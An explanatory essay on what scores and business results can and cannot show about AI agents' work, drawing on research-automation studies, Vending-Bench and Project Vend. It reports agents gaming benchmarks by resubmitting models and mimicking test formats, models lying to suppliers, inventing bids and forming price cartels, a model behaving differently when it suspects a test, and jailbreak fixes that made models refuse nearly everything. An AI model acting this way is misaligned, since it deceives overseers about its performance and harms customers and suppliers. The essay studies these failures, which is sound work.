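A processor's behaviour depends on everything it has done since it started, so its tests have to put it into the right state as well as supply the right input. The 31 changeable registers of a simple RISC-V processor hold 992 bits, which gives about 4 × 10^298 possible states, not counting its memory. Most of these states behave alike, but engineers can't list the exceptions as easily as they can list an adder's difficult input pairs. For example, nobody would have thought to write a test specifically for iteration 238 of Itoh and Kadomoto's benchmark.

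Larger chips combine many processors and other circuits that different teams have designed and verified. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail under real conditions even when each block is correct, the coverage is complete, the formal properties are proved and the software starts up in emulation. For example, one team may have assumed that a memory is always ready, while another team's software switches it off to save power. Sometimes nobody states such an assumption until engineers switch on the first manufactured chip.

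## What scores miss in machine-learning research

Repeating a machine-learning experiment usually costs far less than manufacturing a chip, and most experiments end in a score that a computer can calculate. How much we can conclude from the score depends on what the researcher wanted it for.

Sometimes the score is the goal. An engineer who has to make a training program faster succeeds if the new program takes less time and trains an equally good model. Anyone can check that with a clock and a fixed set of tests, without knowing how the engineer did it.

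In other work, the score is evidence for a claim. Suppose a researcher says that a new training method makes language models more honest, and reports that one model's score on an honesty test rose from 60% to 70%. A computer can confirm both numbers, but the claim also covers other models, questions and situations. The numbers support it only if the test measures honesty, the comparison was fair, and the researcher didn't pick the luckiest of many attempts. Someone has to read the experiment to check these conditions.

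### When the score is the goal

Anthropic runs the same speed test on every model it releases, as *When AI builds itself* explains. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must pass every correctness check that the original passed. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

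These figures are comparable only if several things stay fixed:

- **The starting code.** Suppose the original program takes 52 minutes and the model cuts that to one. If an engineer had already got the original down to 13 minutes, the same final program would count as a speed-up of 13 times.
- **The correctness checks.** Without them, an agent could save time by training a smaller model or stopping early.
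- **The hardware.** A faster processor would speed up even unchanged code.

Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. Comparing models is more informative, and a rise from 3 to 52 times is far too large to be timing noise. The comparison with people is less precise, because a researcher with more than eight hours might achieve well over 4 times.

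*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the older benchmarks built on the same principle. RE-Bench has seven automatically scored research-engineering problems, on which researchers can compare agents with human experts under time limits. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. It scores each entry by the competition's own metric and compares the result with the human leaderboard. PaperBench, in which agents replicate published AI papers, relies more on reading, because a model grades the work against a detailed rubric.

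All three date from 2024 or 2025, so their original results are now mainly of historical interest. Scores on this kind of task can become outdated quickly. Anthropic reports that on CORE-Bench, where an agent reruns the code and data behind a published paper, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

### A high score on a broader question

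In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that had a clear score but asked a more general question, which was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that the method recovered:

(s − f) / (c − f)

Here f is the weak model's performance, c is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers, and s is the strong model's performance when the weak model supervises it. If f is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the method recovers 75% of the gap between f and c.

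Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Rechecking the 97% would not have revealed this, because the number was correct for the models in the experiment.

### Two papers rejected by the experts on the question

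Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research without a ready-made score. For such tests, some AI developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but they can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. Conference reviews are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

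Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the main question from a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the problem.

They did this with two papers under submission to NeurIPS. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days each, $3,000 for model use, processors for experiments and internet access. One had to find out whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other had to design a detector that warns when a kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The detector had to work without the right answers for the new data and exploit something particular to that kind of model.

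The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The team fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Beforehand, 9 of 11 survey respondents had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers still failed. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject. He had several objections:

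- The agent studied five traits, such as cheerful and verbose, without a principled reason for choosing them. When it expanded the list to ten, its results didn't extend.
- It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The model could therefore score well by picking up vocabulary, which made the measure potentially circular.
- The training data was small, and the agent gave little reason for its size or coverage.
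- The method was no better than an existing way of steering models, so it was unclear what problem it solved.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the detector paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also offered a detector that didn't use internal signals, but he thought it largely repeated published work.

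The evidence for this detector was also weak. It beat two rival methods on artificial data, but the agent had written its own version of one of them even though the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original, because the agent's version might perform worse. On real data, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5, and the agent didn't test the rival methods on that data.

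Most of these objections would stand even if every number were correct. The agents supplied a script to reproduce all their results, so an outcome check could have confirmed the numbers without detecting the circular measure or the conclusion, drawn from a few failures, that something was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to get a more impressive result, and Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations.

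Model graders flagged many of the same problems. The agents could send drafts to a reviewing agent and to outside AI review tools, and the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. In one review it called the traits "hand-picked", as Africa did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run better experiments. It's hard to know how good these graders were, because both papers deserved rejection and a grader that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

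Lack of time or money doesn't seem to explain the failures. The personality agent set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five hours. The detector agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and never went back to look for a new one. Each spent less than half of its model budget.

The study covers only two papers, since each needs days of review by an expert on its exact question. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper, even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias.

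A second attempt at the detector question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, had most of the same faults, though this agent did find real data. Later models may do better, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

### Fixing ten known failures

Agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better when people had decided in advance what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had the agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful).

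Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Agents could see what the others had tried and how well it had worked. The process ran for up to 48 hours.

Every failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the score was the share of the distance from the untrained model's result, b, to a perfect result that the new result, s, had covered:

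(s − b) / (1 − b)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method covers 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements were general:

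- **A held-out benchmark.** This tested the same failure in a different setting. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- **Conversations with an auditor.** In a tool called Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a model grader scores the conversation. The new methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.
- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

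The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to take into the last two tests, which could have favoured a method that scored well on it by luck. Nobody chose a method by its Petri score, so Petri remained an independent test.

Giving the agents several benchmarks to improve mattered. When one team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data a model processes, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark that the team hadn't used, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

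A single benchmark can also give a useless model a high score. In a test on jailbreaks, some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything. The scores were accurate in that the model had stopped helping attackers. But in a separate test of harmless requests, the model helped with only 6% in the worst case, while the researchers required at least 58%.

These outcome checks replaced much of an expert reader's work, but setting them up required reading. The researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it, and chose held-out tests that differed usefully from the originals. This work counts toward F in the first section's cost formula, and F was spread over the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. An AI monitor read the code for each method before it ran. Tests like these weren't readily available for the questions in Kirgis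 and colleagues' study, where deciding what to measure was part of the research.

### The best of 100 equal methods

Anyone who tries many methods and reports the best one tends to overstate how good it is. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of all questions of a certain kind, and a researcher tests it on 1,000 of them. The standard error, which is the typical difference between the measured score and the true one, is

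√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or about 1.3 percentage points. The researcher now tries 100 variants of the method, all exactly as good as each other. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will on average score about 2.5 standard errors too high:

2.5 × 1.26 ≈ 3.2 points

The winner appears to score about 83.2%, and the researcher may report an improvement that doesn't exist.

The variants normally answer the same 1,000 questions, so their errors aren't independent. If the questions happen to be easy, every variant scores too high, and this doesn't help one beat another. Only luck that differs between variants can decide the winner. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two variants, the expected exaggeration becomes

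3.2 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, that is 1.6 points. Variants of one model often get the same questions wrong, so the correlation may well be high. But an unusually easy set of shared questions could still make all 100 variants look a point or two better than they are.

Fresh data deals with both problems. If the researcher tests the winner once on 1,000 new questions, its earlier luck doesn't carry over, and its expected score is 80% again. The standard error is still 1.3 points, but 10,000 new questions would reduce it to 0.4. If the researcher then makes more variants and picks the one that does best on the new questions, those questions are no longer fresh.

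Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best scores are too high because they took the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. If 150 methods all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best score on one such benchmark would be about 7.5 points too high by luck. Combining several benchmarks reduces this effect, and the improvements on the held-out benchmarks can't come from luck on the original ones.

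The exact order at the top of the leaderboard is less meaningful. On Petri's deception scale, where lower is safer, the winning method scored 5.7 and a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4. Luck in the benchmark scores could be one reason, and Chen and colleagues suggest others, including a limit on how much safer such small models can become.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better result. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had done this. One agent described it in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting was the only form of cheating that worked, and one such entry reached the top three on its leaderboard.

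### Repeated runs and fair comparisons

Repeating an experiment is useful if the researcher reports the average result instead of the best one. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its data. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models of different quality. A larger test can't remove this variation, because it only measures the model from one run more precisely.

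Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, and that a new method is on average 1 point better than an old one. With one run of each, the difference in scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the better method will often lose. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points and the gain is usually visible. Ten runs take ten times as much computing, but a researcher can repeat them under the same conditions, while a business can't repeat last year's sales.

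Chen and colleagues trained each human-designed method with three seeds, but when they removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered, they ran each version only once. Taking away the agents' literature review lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, a result they describe as merely suggestive.

A comparison can also be unfair even if both scores are accurate. In the same study, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven failures that people worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. But the 85% averages only the best of many attempts in each run, while the 20% averages people's first attempts. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best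 human proposal. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison.

### Leaked answers

A fresh test is useful only if the answers haven't leaked to the model, as they did in some software benchmarks.

The effect of a leak can be small, but measuring it takes extra work because the score alone doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic corrected the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds information on the web. An improved search had flagged 11 problems that the model solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

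Chen and colleagues took more precautions than most. Agents submitted a trained model to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data. Some agents still tried to get around the rules. In ten of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark's format.

### Conclusions broader than the experiment

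Even with clean data and a fair comparison, a conclusion can go beyond the evidence. Anthropic's summary says Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but the paper says the methods "largely" preserved them. The difference comes from how the researchers checked for lost capabilities.

Each model took three short tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A method was rejected only if a score fell so far that the 95% confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap. The instruction test had 200 questions, so a method could pass with a drop of up to about 11 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

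Any single drop could be chance, but ten drops out of ten are harder to explain that way. If the methods had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. The results aren't fully independent, because they come from only five original models and use the same questions. Even with only five independent results, the chance would be 1 in 32.

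Comparing the models question by question would have been a more sensitive check. Suppose that, on a 200-question test, training makes a model fail 30 questions it used to pass and pass 10 it used to fail. Its score drops by 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.1, which is strong evidence of damage. The researchers' rule could have accepted this training method anyway, because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions.

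On Anthropic's research blog, the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is closer to what the experiment tested. The agents could improve only what a benchmark or an auditing tool already measured, and some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

The main concern of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't.

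In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues came closer to that situation. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But this time the agent was working to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer the independent test it had been for the smaller models.

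## Business results as noisy checks on an agent's work

A company's quarterly results look like an ideal outcome check for an agent that runs a shop or forecasts demand, even though nobody can rerun the quarter. The accounts already exist, so the check takes almost no extra work, and nobody has to read how the agent made its decisions. Profit is also closer to what the owner wants than any test suite result, because a sale shows that a customer wanted the product enough to pay for it.

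Business results are less reliable for judging a single long task. Suppose an agent takes over a café in April and profit has risen 10% by July. Warm weather or a rival closing could explain the rise. The agent may also have stopped maintaining the coffee machines, which will cost money next year, or cheated a supplier who hasn't noticed yet, and the July accounts would look the same in all these cases.

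### A year in charge of a simulated vending machine

A simulation removes some of these problems, because every agent can start from the same position and the year can be run again. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched the web for suppliers, ordered stock by email and set prices. An AI model wrote the suppliers' replies. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, product range, weekday, season and weather, plus random noise. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

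The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. The models tested are now long out of date, but their logs still show that a reader can learn little from the final balance about why a run went well or badly.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model tried to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived. It treated the error as a system failure, announced that the business had closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found that most breakdowns, in both strong and weak models, began with the same misunderstanding about deliveries. Nobody could have worked out from the balance that waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

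The logs of the best run also show that the model kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. Unsold stock counted at its purchase price, so buying too much didn't lower the score.

The two researchers' company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a full year over 3,000 to 6,000 messages and is scored only on the final bank balance. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds.

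GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported averages for three newer models over six runs each: $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, or four times Astra's balance, as cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

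The spread between runs of the same model is still large. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 with an average of $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 with an average of $10,937 ± $1,181, so the $245 difference between them doesn't show which is better. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is harder to judge, because it is about four standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, but less than two if they are standard errors.

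Knowledge of the test can also affect a result. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model recognised the simulation and recalled the demand calculation from the original paper. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed only small orders and bargained weakly. Its low balance may therefore reflect how it behaves when it thinks someone is testing it more than how it would run a shop.

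Researchers have built similar simulations of online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so some newer benchmarks also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude, under the name Claudius, run a real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions to make a profit and keep its balance at or above $0. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers through Slack, the office messaging service. People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

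The first phase, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling several products at a substantial loss, including tungsten cubes. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which went much better. By December, the shop had largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. But a lot had changed in those months:

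- Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model.
- Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and browse suppliers' websites.
- It had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.
- A second agent became its manager, and a third designed and sold merchandise.
- The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.
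- Employees grew tired of pressing for discounts.

The profit figures can't separate these causes. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes, but it bases this on watching the shop, with no second shop under the old arrangements to compare. The shop also ran only once, so we don't know how much results would vary between runs.

Results also depend on the customers. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the versions of the system from both phases in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Most shops have less mischievous customers, but an owner couldn't have learned of this risk from the profit made in a friendly office.

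Some of Claudius's worst decisions appear in the Slack messages but not in the profit figures. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the manager agent was ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and withdrew the offer when another employee objected. The profit figures may also overstate the agents' performance if nobody charged the shop for the time people spent correcting the agents' mistakes.

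Andon Labs now has agents running larger businesses. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the company opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April 2026, and that both were still losing money in September. Rent and wages are high, so an experienced manager might have lost money too. Andon Labs has read what the agents do and concludes that their decisions improve with each new model.

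### Eleven years of weekly profits

Suppose an owner wants to know whether a new agent earns more than the old one. The number of weeks each agent needs is given by a standard formula for comparing two equal groups, or arms:

n = 2(z1 + z2)²(σ/δ)²

Here n is the number of independent weeks in each arm, σ is the standard deviation of weekly profit, and δ is the smallest improvement the owner wants to detect. The value of z1 depends on how often the owner will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of z2 depends on the power, the chance of detecting an improvement of size δ if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

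If weekly profit has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean and the improvement is 5%, then σ/δ is 6 and

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² ≈ 565

To detect a small difference in profit between two agents, each would have to run a shop for nearly 11 years. By then, the owner would have replaced both agents many times. Detecting a 20% improvement would take only about 35 weeks, because the time required is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement. An owner can therefore use profit to identify a disastrous agent fairly quickly, but not to distinguish a good agent from a slightly better one.

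Weekly results aren't independent, since something like a nearby building site may bring in extra customers for months. If the correlation between one week and the next is ρ, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, the owner needs about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as many weeks. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 1,049 weeks, or about 20 years.

The owner could shorten the test considerably by putting two machines side by side, giving one to each agent, and comparing their profits each week. Weather and holidays affect both machines, so much of the noise cancels. If the correlation between the two machines' profits is r, the number of weeks needed falls to 1 − r times the original figure. At a correlation of 0.8, the test would take 113 weeks, or just over two years. But neighbouring machines compete for customers, so an agent could win the comparison by taking sales from the other machine without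 increasing the total.

Adding shops also saves time. With 100 shops, each arm reaches 565 shop-weeks in less than six weeks. The shops must be assigned at random, and there must be enough of them to average out lasting differences such as location.

In a simulation, the owner can run as many years as the budget allows. Andon Labs puts the model cost of one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for Astra. If balances had a standard deviation of $1,500 between runs, an owner with six runs per model could reliably detect only differences of about $2,400 or more. Detecting a $1,000 difference would take about 36 runs per model, which would cost roughly $17,000 for Opus 5.5 alone. That is affordable, but more runs improve only the estimate of how well the model runs the simulated machine. They don't show whether real customers respond differently to prices.

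### Skill and luck in trading and forecasting

Trading looks like an easier case because prices change every second. Suppose an agent really does beat the market by 5 percentage points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 15 points. The market acts as the paired comparison, so the 2 drops out of the formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/5)² ≈ 71 years

Recording the results daily doesn't shorten the time this takes. A trading day brings about 1/250 of the year's expected gain but about 1/16 of the year's standard deviation, so a day's result is much noisier relative to its expected gain. An agent can learn faster only by making many independent bets.

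A short contest therefore mostly tests luck. If six agents with no skill traded for a month with the same variability and independent results, the winner would on average beat the market by about 5.5 points, which would look very large if annualised. Selecting the winner inflates the result in the same way as selecting the best of many research scores.

A few rounds of Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending machines at one location, are weak evidence of which agent is best. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. If all three models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-three chance that one of them would win at least three games. The stronger evidence is that GPT-6 Sol also earned much more than the other two when each model ran a machine alone.

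Forecasting contests can collect more evidence because each question gives a separate result. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster's score is 0.01 lower on average than another's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. By the paired formula, detecting this difference takes 784 questions. Ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Even a large contest about next month's events may provide little evidence about who can forecast the next decade.

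### Randomized experiments on live products

The best business check is a randomized experiment on a product with many users. A website randomly shows each visitor either the old or the new version of a page. Both groups visit during the same weeks and see the same news and competitors' prices, so outside events can't favour one version. Any difference between the groups is due to the change or to chance, and the formula gives the number of visitors needed to make chance an unlikely explanation.

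Suppose 5% of visitors buy something, and the owner wants to detect a rise to 5.25%. For a yes-or-no result, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share who buy, so the experiment needs about 120,000 visitors in each of its two groups. A site with a million visitors a week gets enough for both groups in two days, though it would normally run the experiment for at least a week to include a weekend. A shop with 500 visitors a week would need more than nine years.

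Randomizing customers works well for testing one change to one page. But an agent that runs a business for a year makes thousands of decisions, and many of them, such as signing a lease or replacing a supplier, affect all customers at once. The owner can't give half the customers one warehouse and half another. To test the agent's management as a whole, the owner has to randomize entire shops, so the sample is small again. A company that hires an agent for a single project, such as entering a new country, has nothing to randomize.

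Experiments can also mislead when users affect one another. If a delivery app gives half its customers priority, their orders arrive sooner partly because everyone else's arrive later. The experiment shows a benefit that would disappear if every customer had priority.

### Early measures of long-run results

Even a large experiment usually ends long before the results that matter are known. A subscription company cares about how many customers stay for years, but it may have to choose a sign-up page this month, so it uses an early measure, or proxy, such as the number of new subscribers.

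Suppose 50 of 1,000 visitors subscribe through the old page and 60% of them stay for a year, which leaves 30 subscribers. A more insistent page persuades 60 of 1,000 visitors to subscribe, but only 45% of them stay, which leaves 27. The new page raises subscriptions, the proxy, by 20% but reduces the real goal, year-long subscribers, by 10%. A larger experiment that measured only subscriptions would make the company more confident in the worse page.

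In Project Vend, Anthropic added the manager agent, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving away too much. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager was therefore a success only by the first two measures. Refunds and credits also gave up the whole price of an item, while discounts gave up only part of it.

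If the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, they would have cost $300. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would have risen to $340. Anthropic doesn't give the real amounts, but it suspects that the business began to make money despite the manager, Seymour Cash. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

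This could happen without anyone intending it. The manager shared Claudius's eagerness to please, so when discounts became harder to give, they were generous in other ways. An agent trained on a proxy has a stronger incentive to find such workarounds than one merely asked to monitor it.

A company can check a proxy by keeping a small random group of customers on the old version for a year and comparing the long-run results. It can also look at past experiments to see whether early gains lasted. Past experiments are a weaker guide when an agent tries something new, because the link between the proxy and the goal may depend on the tactics people used before.

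### High profits and dishonest conduct

Supplier negotiations in Vending-Bench give the clearest examples of dishonesty that a balance can hide. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. It also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted several months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00. The competing supplier matched the false price, so the accounts showed the result of the lie as a saving.

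Models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. Both tests require reading the logs.

The table lists the average balances from solo runs alongside what Andon Labs found in the logs. The cartels, in which rivals agree to keep prices high, occurred in the Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids.

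| Model | Average balance | Conduct found in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, and proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments as a written policy, and refused most refunds |
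| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | The prices it quoted were real |

The honest models are at the top and bottom of this table, so an owner couldn't tell from the balance whether a model was honest. Astra's result also shows that a model doesn't have to lie to do well.

Misconduct may still earn a particular model more money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. A developer who trained models on the balance alone would have reinforced the older behaviour. The better behaviour didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model tested lied to a supplier about a competing quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

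Price-fixing is illegal in the United States and many other countries, but a real company might not hear from a regulator for years. Until then, the cartel would improve every financial measure the owner watched. It would also harm customers and suppliers, whose losses never appear in the company's accounts.

TechRepublic cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. An agent that suspects it is being tested might lie more readily to suppliers it believes are fictional, or less readily because it expects someone to read the logs.

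A model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in one simulated year. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need at least 3,000 hours to read all of those logs. An auditor therefore has to search for suspicious passages or have another model look for them, and could miss a lie that nobody thought to search for.

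## Reports, analysis and design that must be read

A shop's accounts at least measure how the shop did, but much office work produces no comparable figure. If a company stays out of a country because of a market analysis, nobody will see the sales it might have made there. A legal memo may never be tested, because most disputes don't reach a court. Even when there is an outcome, it may not reflect the quality of the work. A financial model can be wrong about next year even though it was the best forecast anyone could have made, and a well-designed product can fail because its price was too high.

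Results that do arrive usually come too late to help the client, who has to accept or reject the work within days of delivery, so someone has to read it. A good reader asks whether the work answers the question, leaves out anything important and shows sound judgement. They also ask whether it suits its audience, since a memo that a specialist lawyer would admire may be useless to a director with ten minutes to read it.

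### The claims in a loan report

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank asks an agent whether to lend money to a furniture maker. The company had sales of €120 million in 2025 and an operating profit of €12 million. The loan would cost it €8 million a year in interest and repayments. The agent writes a report in favour of the loan, which includes these points:

| Point in the report | How to check it | What a pass leaves open |
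|---|---|---|
| Profit was 10% of sales | Software recomputes it | Whether the inputs are right |
| Profit covers the payments 1.5 times | Software recomputes it | Whether the profit will last |
| Sales were €120 million | A person or model finds the figure in the accounts | Whether these are the right accounts |
| Sales will grow 8% a year | An expert compares this with the market and the order book | Whether the expert is right |
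| Sales growth is on page 1 and rising debt is in an appendix | An expert judges whether this gives a fair picture | Whether other experts would agree |
| Nothing about the largest customer | An expert notices the gap | Any other gaps |

Recomputing totals and formulas takes seconds, but matching figures to their sources needs more care. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a similar task, in which an agent has to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. In two attempts the agent takes 100 million from a draft, and in a third it takes 120 million from the final version. It gives all three amounts in dollars, though the source is in euros. A checker that only looked up the cited page would pass the draft figure, because the figure does appear in the draft.

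Software can also confirm that €120 million grows to €176 million after five years at 8% a year, or to €139 million at 3%. Choosing between the two growth rates takes knowledge of the furniture market.

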